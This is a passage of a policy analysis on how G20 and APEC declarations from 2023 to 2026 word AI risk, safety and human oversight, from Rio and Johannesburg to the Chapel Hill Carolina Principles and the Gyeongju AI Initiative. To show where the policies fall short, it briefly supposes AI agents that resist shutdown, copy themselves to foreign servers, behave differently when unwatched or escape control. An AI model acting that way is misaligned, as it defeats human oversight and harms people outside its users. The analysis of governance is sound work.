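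UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation in 2021, when the United States was not a member. Reaffirming it at Rio was therefore a small step for the United States, as welcoming the OECD's principles in 2019 had been for China. UNESCO's members had agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The G20 leaders referred to the recommendation without repeating this rule, which is clearer on human oversight than anything in their declaration.

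The Rio declaration was also the first in which G20 leaders named a particular type of AI, "generative AI". This category is much wider than frontier AI and includes, for example, phone apps that draw cartoons. The leaders presented it as an opportunity that also brings "challenges". They did not single out the most capable models as dangerous, so the phrase does not count as level 4.

Most of the Rio declaration's additions on AI concern who benefits from the technology and who has a say in it. Of the three entirely new sentences in paragraph 77, one is about generative AI and the other two are about the United Nations and the digital divide.

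Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders named more specific harms than they had in New Delhi. In paragraph 29 they wrote that new technologies such as AI had "dramatically impacted" the speed and reach of disinformation and hate speech. In paragraph 78 they acknowledged that AI poses "risks" for workers' "rights and well-being", and welcomed a plan by the labour ministers to write guidelines for AI at work. In paragraph 28 they called for more discussion of AI's effects on copyright holders. All of this is level 2 wording. The Rio text includes wording that applies to workers whose employers score them by algorithm, which the New Delhi text hardly did.

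### Where the digital ministers went further

The digital ministers of the G20 (2024) had met in Maceió, in north-eastern Brazil, on 13 September. Their statement contains the G20's most specific wording on human oversight in these two years. They wrote that AI that personalises, moderates or generates online content should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight". The ministers named a type of system and left out "appropriate". They also added "auditable", which gives the overseer something to inspect. A video platform that followed this would keep records of why its software had removed a clip, so that an employee could check them. However, "should" makes this a recommendation, and its purpose is to protect "information integrity", meaning a supply of reliable and diverse information.

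The leaders copied the ministers' passage on disinformation nearly word for word but omitted this sentence. They kept the ministers' call for transparency and explainability in algorithms and content moderation. They also left out the ministers' commitment to "risk-based" policies, a term usually understood to mean stricter rules for more dangerous uses, and used "pro-innovation" instead. As at Osaka, the more precise wording on safeguards appeared only in the ministers' text.

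The ministers worried most that AI could widen "digital divides" within and between countries. The German technology site heise online singled out the same warning in *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*. An annex adds that without "suitable guardrails" AI systems could worsen bias and economic inequality. The main remedies in both passages are training, computing power and shared technology, which would give more people access to AI systems but would not make the systems easier to control.

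### Brazil's aims, and the absence of frontier AI

Brazil had planned for this emphasis from the start. The G20 Digital Economy Working Group chose "Sustainable Development and Inequality Reduction" as the theme of its AI work and held a seminar on it in Brasília on 17 April 2024 that also covered digital sovereignty. Brazil also wanted the G20 to address disinformation. According to the presidency's site, G20 Brasil (2024), the Maceió declaration would be the first by G20 ministers to mention the subject. The leaders' declaration includes both themes, so Brazil largely got what it wanted on AI.

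Outside groups mostly asked for similar things. Four of the G20's official "engagement groups", representing civil society, trade unions, think tanks and women, published the *São Luís Declaration* (2024) in September. They asked for infrastructure, decent work and non-discriminatory AI suited to the Global South, and drew attention to the energy and water that AI consumes. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that the groups expected the governments to consider their recommendations.

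It is hard to tell how much difference the groups made. In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the presidency's site, Blanchet (2024) partly credits public participation for the inclusion of AI in the Rio declaration. But several of the principles he mentions, such as explainability, privacy and data protection, had been in the New Delhi list a year earlier. The groups more plausibly influenced the new passages on work and unequal access, though what they asked for there was what Brazil wanted anyway.

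None of the published accounts of Brazil's G20 presidency mentions a proposal on frontier AI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The omission is more striking than in 2023 because both the United States and China had since accepted wording on frontier AI at Bletchley, a year before the Rio summit. Biden and Xi also agreed on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was two days before the summit opened, too late to expect much change in a text that sherpas had spent months negotiating. The leaders instead looked forward to discussions in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force" on AI, which South Africa set up in 2025.

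## The G20 in 2025 and 2026: a declaration without the United States, then a year under its presidency

South Africa took over the G20 presidency in December 2024 and set up the task force on AI that leaders had looked forward to at Rio de Janeiro. Leaders adopted the Johannesburg declaration on 22 November 2025 without the United States. Its AI section builds on the task force's work, and the declaration repeats the phrase "appropriate human oversight" from the two previous declarations. In September 2026, under the US presidency, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed a statement on AI and other new technologies that does not mention human oversight.

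### Why the United States stayed away

President Trump announced on 7 November 2025 that no American official would attend the Johannesburg summit. He said that white Afrikaners in South Africa were being killed and were losing their farms, which the South African government denies. In December, Marco Rubio added complaints about the forum itself in his article announcing the working groups for the American year. He wrote that South Africa had built its G20 programme around climate change, diversity and aid, and had ignored American objections to joint texts. Konstantinos Komaitis, in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, likewise attributed the absence partly to concerns about the host and partly to disagreements over the process, and none of these reasons concerns AI.

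The United States also tried to prevent a declaration, but the leaders adopted one by consensus, according to a report by the Indian news agency PTI in the Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025). They adopted it at the start of the summit rather than the end, which CADE's *G20 leaders adopt Johannesburg Declaration with focus on global inequality* attributes to South Africa's effort to secure agreement early. As at New Delhi, the leaders' discussion of AI at the summit therefore could not have changed the wording.

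### What Johannesburg kept from Rio, and what it lost

The AI section runs from paragraph 44 to 47. Paragraph 45 repeats word for word the Rio list of matters that "must be addressed", from human rights to data governance, with "appropriate human oversight" again between safety and ethics. The declaration therefore stays at level 3 on the wording scale.

The text around the list covers less than it did in 2024. In Rio, the G20 leaders said they would seek an approach to regulation that "will limit risks", and the Johannesburg AI section has no equivalent sentence. They also promised further discussions "on international governance for AI". In Johannesburg they promised further discussions "to unlock the full potential of AI", share its benefits and "mitigate risks", and the word "governance" appears only in "data governance" and in the task force's name. The section also omits the earlier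 sentences on generative AI and its challenges and on risks to workers. The leaders recalled the New Delhi and Rio declarations by name, but only for "our commitments to harness the potential" of new technologies.

The leaders focused the AI section on Africa. In paragraph 47, they welcomed an "AI for Africa Initiative" and encouraged access to computing power, training and representative datasets, along with "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". In paragraph 46, they noted a new facility at UNESCO to help countries write AI policies. Outside the AI section, in paragraph 68, they supported using AI and crypto-assets in finance while "mitigating their accompanying risks", which is level 1 wording.

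The task force had been a little more specific. Its chair's statement, issued in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, records a commitment to AI policy that is risk-based, human-centred, development-oriented and innovation-friendly. It also affirms every country's right to develop, use and regulate AI under international law and its own applicable rules. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications provides the statement in Japanese. The leaders' AI section omitted the term "risk-based", as it had in 2024, even though the digital ministers used it in Maceió that year. A chair's statement carries less weight than a text that all members adopt, because the chair can issue it in their own name.

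Komaitis wrote that the declaration "insisted" AI must be "human-centered" and "development-oriented", but neither term is in the AI section. Both closely match the chair's statement, so he may have confused the two documents. His broader point, that Johannesburg tied AI to development more closely than any earlier summit, fits the text well. He saw "some truth" in the view that the summit was a win for China, but thought it mattered more that India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia had played a central part in shaping the result.

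### Did the risk wording grow stronger without Washington?

The G20's wording on AI did not become stronger without the United States, and in places it became weaker. The other members left the list unchanged and dropped the sentence on limiting risks. If they had had stronger wording ready and only the United States had opposed it, they could have adopted it in Johannesburg.

This is only one case, though, and the text might have stayed the same for other reasons. Officials had been working on it for most of the year, and Trump ruled out sending any American official only two weeks before the summit. South Africa was trying to get a long declaration adopted despite American opposition, so it had good reason to reuse agreed language and avoid new arguments. The members also knew that the United States would chair the G20 next, and their declaration committed them to "working together under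 the United States' Presidency in 2026". China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia could also still object to a phrase. Probably nobody with influence over the text was pushing hard for control-risk wording, whether or not the Americans would have blocked it.

### Who met in Chapel Hill

The United States reduced the G20's programme after taking over the presidency. Rubio had announced that it would not invite South Africa's government to that year's meetings, although the Johannesburg declaration had called for all members to take part "on an equal footing in all its events including Summits". *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing sources, that by July the American hosts had removed much of the agenda's substance and saw the summit mainly as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet.

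AI stayed on the agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had helped to bring about the OECD principles in 2019, hosted the Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States wanted members not to set up new institutions to govern AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety. China's embassy would not say whether China would attend.

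China's science minister, Yin Hejun, led a delegation to the sessions that Kratsios chaired on innovation policy, public services and skills, according to Cailian Press's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026). Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua took part in the trade sessions on intellectual property, standards and supply chains, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Between them, the two met officials from the United States, Brazil, Italy, Russia, Britain and Argentina. Japan sent its trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, according to a Kyodo report carried in RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who attended in person, and Elon Musk, who joined by video.

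The statement does not list the ministers who agreed to it. It opens by calling them the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the UK government's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) similarly says the text was agreed by the ministers "who met in North Carolina". This careful wording would fit a meeting with a member absent, and South Africa is the obvious candidate. Lutnick told reporters that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, counting the two unions, so his figure would be correct without South Africa, though he may only have been thinking of the forum's name.

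China's consent on AI was significant because China was willing to hold out against the American chair on other issues that week. G20 finance ministers were meeting in Asheville, in the same state, and China agreed to only part of their text. It objected to wording on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). China's foreign ministry then said it "deeply regrets" that the meeting had produced no communiqué, in remarks reproduced in Yuyuan Tantian's *Why China Regrets That This G20 Meeting Failed to Issue a Communiqué* (2026).

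### The Carolina Principles

The ministers of the G20 (2026) arranged their statement in six "pillars": innovation policy, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The first contains the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which follow a technology from the laboratory to the customer:

- **Research.** Governments should invest in basic research, attract private money and remove "bottlenecks that delay research and development".
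- **Commercialisation.** They should promote "secure real-world testing and validation" and strengthen the route from development to market.
- **Adoption.** They should apply the rules that already exist in each sector where appropriate, and keep new regulation for "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address".

Nothing in the principles is specific to AI. Kratsios told reporters that they could apply to "any novel development and within any legal system". He gave drone deliveries as an example of something that did need new rules, because aviation law had not been designed for them.

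The adoption principle matters most for risk. Under it, a medical regulator would check an AI system that reads X-rays, and a banking regulator would check one that approves loans. This works well when the danger comes from a particular use, but not for a general-purpose model, which has no single sector and might cause harm inside the company that built it before any hospital or bank had bought it. Loss of control would often be a risk of this kind. The ministers' introduction has the same gap, since it supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to the deployment of technology but does not mention its development.

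The principle makes an exception for novel considerations. An AI agent that resists being shut down is surely one, and hardly any existing rules were written with such an agent in mind. A minister who wanted to require tests for frontier AI could therefore cite the Carolina Principles in support, much as Kratsios cited drones, but the text would not oblige anyone else to follow.

The principles present testing as a step toward bringing AI to market, as the 2019 annex did. The public-services pillar has more detail on evaluation, but the purpose is still to find out what is worth buying. Governments are to pilot AI systems, develop metrics for each use and "track the performance of applications" as they spread. A tax office that did all this would learn whether its chatbot had shortened the queue, but not whether the chatbot gave people harmful advice, unless it had chosen to measure that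 too.

### "Secure and trustworthy", but no longer "safe"

At Rio and Johannesburg, the leaders wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The Chapel Hill statement uses "secure and trustworthy" six times but never "safe". The word "safety" appears once, in the pillar on standards, where the ministers wrote that AI could help to "compare safety, performance, simulation, and testing data". This passage is about using AI to compare data on other products, such as machinery that an exporter would otherwise have to test twice, and the safety it mentions is the safety of those products.

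In computing, "secure" usually means that outsiders can't break into a system, steal it or tamper with it, so the word doesn't replace "safe". A well-guarded model could still delete a customer's files while trying to finish a task. Some officials may use "secure" more loosely, to cover safety as well, but the leaders had used both words two years running before "safe" was dropped.

| Subject | Johannesburg leaders' declaration, November 2025 | Chapel Hill ministers' statement, September 2026 |
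|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not join | Hosted and agreed |
| China | Agreed | Agreed |
| Desired qualities of AI | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Secure and trustworthy" |
| Human oversight | "Appropriate human oversight" | No wording |
| Rights | "Protection of human rights" | "Respect for fundamental freedoms" |
| Risks | "Mitigate risks" | "Protecting our peoples from risks" |
| G20 AI Principles | "Reaffirm" | "Acknowledge" |
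| International work on AI | "International cooperation and further discussions"; a role for the United Nations | "Engagement in international discussions"; no mention of the United Nations |

The Chapel Hill statement would be at level 1 if it were a leaders' declaration, because the ministers mentioned risks from new technology without specifying them. Level 3 covers the safety of AI systems as well as human oversight, so anyone who takes "secure" to include safety could place the statement there. The statement does not use the word "oversight" or any other phrase about people stepping in while a system runs. The closest phrase is "transparent institutional accountability", one of the conditions for using AI in government, which concerns the public body rather than the software.

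The ministers also used a weaker verb for the G20 AI Principles. Leaders had reaffirmed the principles in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the ministers only acknowledged "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". The Chapel Hill text therefore refers to human oversight only indirectly, through the "capacity for human determination" in the 2019 annex. The ministers did not mention the New Delhi or Rio declarations, which list oversight as a separate item.

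Not all of this should be read as hostility to safety. The meeting was about innovation, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents the result entirely in terms of growth, investment and intellectual property. Ministers also encouraged work to "advance measurement science for AI", and tests of dangerous capabilities need better measurement too. Press summaries were sometimes harsher than the text. RYT9's headline described the G20 as warning against rules that are too strict, but the ministers criticised "outdated or inflexible" rules, and a strict rule is not necessarily either.

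### Sovereignty, and the choice of models

In the introduction to their statement, the G20 ministers called on each member to write its own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" in doing so, though members could still take part in talks with other countries. This gave the United States part of what it had asked for. The statement contains no objection to new international bodies, but it also provides no basis for creating one, and it no longer mentions the United Nations.

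The Cape Town chair's statement had already recorded each country's right to regulate AI, and China often appeals to sovereignty in digital policy, so the emphasis on sovereignty was not purely American. But the Cape Town statement paired that right with an appeal for all countries to help build a fair and safe global environment for AI. Under the Chapel Hill statement, members' own policies should *allow for* international work. This is awkward for any risk that crosses borders. If an AI agent copied itself from a server in one country to one in another, neither government could deal with it alone, and the Chapel Hill statement gives them no shared duty even to warn each other.

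China asked for more international governance than it got. Jiang quoted Xi Jinping's call for countries to coordinate their AI rules and standards and to form a global framework with broad support. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for standards, and he praised open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Yin spoke of both opportunities and challenges, and of AI that puts people first. In the published accounts of their remarks, neither mentioned human oversight or loss of control. China and the United States differed at Chapel Hill over who should write the rules and who should benefit.

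China also accepted some lines that American officials usually direct at Beijing, such as a promise to address forced technology transfer and "unnecessary data localization mandates". It agreed to the text as a package, and the thin wording on safety may have been one of the parts it cared about least.

The statement's most unusual sentence is about consumers. After recognising that "market competition alongside standards" can help to produce secure and trustworthy models, the ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition. Taken literally, this is a forecast that commits nobody to anything. It may be mostly about trade. American and Chinese companies compete for customers in other countries, and each government would like those customers to be free to choose its companies' models.

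Competition addresses only some of the risks. Customers notice when a model is slow, expensive or often wrong, and they can leave, but they can't easily tell whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. Even a customer who could tell might not care enough to leave, because much of the harm from a system that escaped control would fall on people who had never used it. Harm to outsiders is also the usual reason for regulating chemical plants instead of relying on competition alone. The ministers left room for standards alongside competition but did not say what the standards should require.

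In the same days, the chair of the Financial Stability Board gave G20 finance officials a more worried account of AI, telling them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* reports that the finance ministers backed investment in AI while calling for responsible innovation and stronger measures against financial crime that uses technology. These concerns were about misuse and instability. The G20 still had no equivalent of the Board for frontier AI, and the United States held that members should not create one.

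### What is known about Miami

The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. As of 5 December, they had not issued a declaration, and no draft of the AI passage was public.

The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of articles produced with the G20 Research Group, lists three themes: economic growth through "smart regulation and fair trade", affordable energy, and technology. The technology theme reads "Supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration seems to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the Commerce Department's website has a section with that name. If the phrase entered the declaration, it would be level 0 wording, even though some readers might find it alarming. To reach level 4,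 the leaders would have to name superintelligent systems as a source of danger.

Marat Berdyev, the Russian ambassador responsible for the G20, said that the draft declaration was in an "advanced form" but that members still disagreed on some sections, particularly trade, according to РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). The newspaper Izvestia, which had interviewed him, added that the United States wanted the text to legitimise some trade restrictions. Berdyev's published remarks do not mention AI, perhaps because the language on it is settled or because it matters less to Russia. Russia is sending Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov to the summit, according to Волков (2026), in *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*.

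The sherpas can draw on two pieces of agreed language, the Chapel Hill statement and the Rio list. The Chapel Hill statement is more recent, the current American administration helped to write it, and Yicai described the ministers' meeting as preparation for the summit. The Rio list includes "appropriate human oversight", but Joe Biden's administration accepted it, and Trump's did not join the declaration that repeated it. The passage is likely to be short, since leaders have usually trimmed what their ministers wrote. However, the Miami text could also draw on a sentence about AI's "potential risks" that Trump and Xi both approved at Shenzhen in November.

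If the leaders follow Chapel Hill, the G20 declaration will omit human oversight for the first time since the phrase first appeared in 2023. If they return to the Rio list, the Trump administration will be accepting the phrase in a G20 leaders' text for the first time.

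## APEC from San Francisco 2023 to Gyeongju 2025: the first AI initiative approved by all 21 members

APEC leaders took up AI later than G20 leaders and wrote less about its risks. Their 2023 and 2024 declarations together contain one sentence on AI. On 1 November 2025, in Gyeongju, South Korea, they adopted a separate document, the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026–2030). It is about growth, skills and investment, and does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "oversight".

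### San Francisco and Lima

Earlier APEC declarations dealt with the digital economy broadly, mainly through a 2017 roadmap covering areas such as networks, data and online trade. The Golden Gate Declaration (APEC, 2023) does not mention AI either. The leaders met in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, about two weeks after the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration. Biden and Xi discussed AI at a separate meeting that week.

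In paragraph 13, the APEC leaders promised to work together to make full use of digital technology, "equitably share its benefits, and mitigate risks". They also welcomed "continued international discussion on governance for digital technology". G20 leaders had adopted nearly the same sentence about AI in New Delhi two months earlier. Both declarations also include a goal of halving the digital gender gap by 2030, so the APEC negotiators probably worked from the G20 text and replaced "AI" with "digital technology".

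It is not known who wanted the change. The United States and China had both accepted the G20 sentence as it stood. Twelve APEC members do not belong to the G20, and some of them may have preferred the term that APEC's own roadmap used. The Golden Gate Declaration, like the Bali declaration, does not mention AI, so it cannot be rated on the wording scale. If "digital technology" is taken to include AI, the sentence is at level 1.

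A year later, in Lima, APEC leaders did mention AI. In paragraph 11 of the Machu Picchu Declaration (APEC, 2024), they recognised its potential for "driving innovation, promoting sustainable economic growth, and transforming various aspects of daily life", which is level 0 wording. They also wrote about minimising the risks of "unprecedented and rapid changes", but the changes they listed were in trade, the environment, food and energy.

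In Lima, the APEC ministers were slightly more cautious than the leaders. They encouraged "responsible development and application of new technologies" and commended the year's discussions on "the benefits and challenges" of AI, while the leaders mentioned only the benefits.

### What the AI Initiative contains

The leaders of APEC (2025) issued the AI Initiative in their own name, so it has more authority than a ministers' statement or the annex that holds the G20 AI Principles. It has three objectives. The first is "resilient economic growth" through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all". The second is to help every member take part in the changes AI brings through cooperation and training. The third is to encourage AI development and adoption through efficient technologies and investment in infrastructure.

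Most of the text lists steps that members might take. They might review how ready their economies are for AI, exchange policies, and set up partnerships between companies and public bodies in different economies. They might also train officials, help small firms adopt AI, retrain workers and teach the public basic digital skills. The leaders also wanted more private investment in data centres and power grids, and more use of AI to manage energy systems.

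The usual verbs are "encourage", "promote", "support" and "explore", and the leaders described several of the actions as voluntary, so a government could ignore the whole list without breaking a promise. But the leaders did arrange some follow-up, which the G20 had not done for its AI Principles in 2019. Two APEC working groups will review progress together every year, with a final review in 2030, and report to the senior officials.

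These reviews cover activity. For example, a member that trained 5,000 civil servants to use a chatbot for pension questions could report that as a success. If the chatbot then gave pensioners wrong advice, the Initiative would not require the government to mention it.

The leaders came closest to risk assessment when they encouraged "AI readiness and impact reviews". The stated purpose of these reviews is to understand each economy's "current state of AI development and adoption" and to identify priorities. A government could also use one to study harm, for example by counting the clerks who have lost their jobs to software. The reviews cover each economy as a whole and do not require testing any particular AI system.

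These are the passages that come nearest to risk, safety or oversight:

| Passage in the AI Initiative | What it is about | Wording level |
|---|---|---|
| "addressing challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape" | Digital change in general | 0, or 1 on a generous reading |
| "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all" | Conditions for innovation and growth | 0 |
| "AI readiness and impact reviews" | How far each economy has adopted AI | 0 |
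| "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" | Realising the benefits of AI | 0 |
| "support workers to navigate the AI transition" | Retraining and access to jobs | 0 |
| "responsible use of AI" | Public awareness and consumer confidence | 0 |

The AI Initiative as a whole is therefore at level 0. The argument for level 1 is that the leaders mentioned "challenges", a word negotiators often use in place of "risks". But the leaders were referring to challenges in the "digital landscape" and did not attribute any of them to AI.

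The case for a high level is stronger for "reliable" than for any other adjective in the text. A reliable system does what its makers intended every time, and engineers often measure this when they test for safety. But a reliable system can still be unsafe. For example, a program that reliably writes convincing emails in a bank's name for anyone who asks can help a swindler commit fraud. The leaders also applied the word to "ecosystems", which could include power supplies and data networks as well as AI models.

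"Trustworthiness" is similarly vague. In the action on consumers, the leaders hoped that better public awareness would lead to "strengthened consumer confidence in AI applications", which could mean confidence gained by fixing a product or by advertising it well. "Human-centered" describes policies on the workforce, education and training, and such policies can fit that description without requiring that anyone be able to switch an AI system off.

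### How "safety" disappeared between August and November

Three months before the summit, APEC's digital ministers (2025) met in Incheon, near Seoul, for APEC's first ministerial meeting on digital policy and AI. Their statement used the word "safety" several times. The ministers wanted technology to "mitigate risks", including those related to "safety, trust, reliability and accessibility". They also recommended "risk management strategies" against digital threats and supported work to improve safety in the use of "digital technologies such as AI".

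The Incheon statement barely reaches level 3 because the ministers named safety as a concern with AI, although they were writing mostly about digital technology as a whole. It does not mention human oversight.

The leaders evidently reused parts of this statement. The ministers had written that "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" were key to realising the benefits of digitalisation for all. The leaders dropped "safety" from the list and called for "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" in realising the benefits of AI for all. They also copied the ministers' phrase about a balanced and human-centred approach to workforce policies, but left out its ending, which mentioned "both the benefits and the challenges" of new technologies.

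"Safety" was probably removed at Gyeongju because somebody objected to the word or expected an objection. Removing it saved one word in a document of several pages, so lack of space does not explain the change, though it could explain why the G20 ministers' phrase about risk was dropped at Osaka.

The available evidence suggests that the United States was more likely than China to have asked for "safe" to be cut at Gyeongju. Three weeks later, China accepted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and "appropriate human oversight" in the G20's Johannesburg declaration, which the United States did not join. Ten months after that, when the United States hosted the G20 ministers at Chapel Hill, "safe" was missing again. But the same American administration had accepted "safety" at Incheon, so it did not reject the word everywhere. Any of the other 19 members could also have asked for the cut, and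 the Korean hosts may have made it themselves to prevent an argument.

Orta (2025), in the Atlantic Council article *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda*, also noticed the change in tone. She contrasted the AI Initiative, which does not deal with regulation, with earlier G7 declarations on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The G20's Rio de Janeiro declaration is a better comparison because China is not in the G7. The American and Chinese governments both accepted those three adjectives in the Rio declaration, less than a year before Gyeongju.

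### AI in the Gyeongju Declaration

The leaders adopted the AI Initiative alongside their main text, the Gyeongju Declaration of APEC (2025). They mentioned AI in seven of the declaration's 25 paragraphs, compared with one in Lima. Most of the seven describe AI as a tool for speeding up customs procedures, helping artists create, improving energy systems or detecting diseases early.

Paragraph 15 summarizes the AI Initiative. The APEC leaders "endorse" it, a firmer verb than the "welcome" that G20 leaders used for their AI Principles in 2019. The APEC leaders also repeat the four nouns that remained from Incheon, again without "safety". The paragraph's most ambitious goal is a society in which "everyone benefits from technological advancements".

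Two other paragraphs are less positive. In paragraph 2, the leaders wrote that AI and demographic change "carry profound and long-term implications" for their economies, without saying whether they expected these to be good or bad. In paragraph 14, they recognised the need for an approach that "maximizes opportunities" and deals with "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape". They also stressed the importance of "strengthening trust and confidence in the digital and AI ecosystem", which might suggest that people had some reason to lack confidence, but the leaders did not give one.

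The Gyeongju Declaration is at level 0 for the same reasons as the AI Initiative. Unlike the G20's Rio declaration, it does not mention risks to workers or AI's effects on copyright holders. The leaders affirmed "robust intellectual property protections" in their paragraph on culture, but mentioned AI there only as "fostering creativity".

### A summit dominated by trade

Trade was harder to negotiate than AI. Trump met Xi on 30 October (Business Recorder, 2025) and left before the leaders' meeting. Xi, on his first visit to South Korea in 11 years, stayed. He spoke against protectionism and in favour of multilateralism, according to Financial News' *‘Gyeongju Declaration’ Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025), and diplomats had worried that this would lead to a clash over the declaration. The newspaper thought Trump and Xi's trade agreement helped to avoid one.

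In Lima, the APEC leaders supported the "rules-based multilateral trading system" and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) central place in it, and called multilateral cooperation "even more important" than before. The Gyeongju Declaration contains neither the word "multilateral" nor any reference to the WTO. In it, the leaders reaffirmed that "robust trade and investment are vital" and noted "various discussions" about the future of global trade.

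The Trump administration had opposed the references to the WTO, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*. Negotiators moved the subject to a lower-ranking text, APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2025), in which the foreign and trade ministers recognised "the importance of the WTO" and called its agreed rules "key to facilitating global trade". Similarly, APEC's approved wording on AI in 2025 includes the word "safety" only in a ministers' statement, but nothing published suggests that anyone arranged this as a compromise, as they did with the WTO.

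Officials negotiated through the night until 7:30 a.m. on the last day, about six hours before President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea announced the result. Lee told reporters that the main disagreements had been over trade and investment. Deborah Elms, a trade policy specialist at the Hinrich Foundation in Singapore, called the agreement "probably a miracle" in Al Jazeera's *APEC leaders wrap up summit after Trump and Xi reach truce* (2025). She said that officials normally finish such texts well in advance, but this time had "swapped out wording" until the last minute.

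None of these accounts mentions a dispute over AI. MLex's headline, *APEC summit embraces AI, people-centered issues as bridge over tariff divides*, presents AI as an issue that brought the members together. That was useful to a host who feared ending the summit without a declaration. It also gave the host a reason to keep AI uncontroversial, because a fight over control-risk wording would have added a second dispute to a negotiation that nearly failed over another issue.

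### What Korea wanted

South Korea's aims for AI changed during the year before the Gyeongju summit. In Lima in November 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed a forum on AI standards among APEC economies, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon proposes forum for AI standards among APEC economies* (2024). He also spoke to business leaders there about competitiveness and the safe use of AI, and referred to the AI Seoul Summit that his government had hosted that May, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Yoon, at 'APEC Business Advisory Council Dialogue'*. South Korea, the next APEC host, therefore had some experience of negotiating about AI safety.

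By March 2025, when APEC's senior officials first met in Gyeongju, South Korea was proposing "guiding principles" for using AI's potential "in an inclusive and sustainable manner", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *First Senior Officials’ Meeting of APEC 2025 Successfully Held in Gyeongju* (2025). The officials' chair, the Korean diplomat Yoon Seong-mee, said that AI had "never been addressed at the APEC", as quoted in China Daily's *S. Korea to host APEC summit with focus on AI* (2025). This was a slight exaggeration, given the sentence on AI from Lima.

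By May the proposal had become an "APEC AI Initiative" with three parts: a shared outlook, training, and investment in "sustainable AI infrastructure". APEC (2025) described its purpose as "inclusive and sustainable growth". In November the leaders kept the three parts but wrote instead of "resilient economic growth" and "resilient AI infrastructure". The word "inclusive" does not appear in the final AI Initiative.

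Inclusiveness mattered to the host. Lee, who became president in June 2025 after Yoon lost office, opened the leaders' session on AI by calling for an "AI-driven society where technological innovation fosters inclusive growth", according to GMA News' *South Korea's Lee Jae Myung pushes for AI-driven society in APEC Summit* (2025). In a speech to business leaders on 29 October, he had announced an "AI for All Initiative" and said he hoped it would become a new standard for APEC, according to Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'* (2025). The phrase "for all" appears several times in the AI Initiative, though not in its title.

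The most likely reason the AI text lost "inclusive" and most uses of "sustainable" is that the United States disliked both words. Rubio's complaints that December about South Africa's G20 programme included its emphasis on diversity and climate change. If American dislike was the reason, negotiators edited the AI text closely enough to replace single adjectives, which makes it less likely that "safety" was dropped by accident.

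South Korea kept most of what it wanted in practice. The AI Initiative includes its plan for an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which will train people and share information. The leaders only "acknowledge Korea's decision" to set it up, and they specify that it will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea", so no other member has to pay for it or work with it. Lee's office could also announce the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China.

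That last description is too broad, as is Orta's statement that the AI Initiative was the first documented agreement endorsed by both countries. Both governments had already approved the Bletchley Declaration and AI passages in several G20 declarations. The Gyeongju initiative was new because APEC leaders gave AI its own document and all 21 members approved it.

### Terms that Washington and Beijing could both accept

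The United States had made its position public by August. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told his audience in Incheon that each APEC economy could either follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" or make a deal to buy American AI. He offered packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government loans if necessary, and said that progress came from sovereignty and human judgment rather than "global governance and technocratic control".

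He also mentioned frontier AI, but only to play it down, saying the real revolution was "not the frontier AI systems themselves" but what people would do with them. He wanted to discuss technology that was ready to use, not "the technology that may arise tomorrow". Loss of control is mostly a concern about systems more capable than those already in use, so an agenda limited to ready-to-use technology leaves little room for it.

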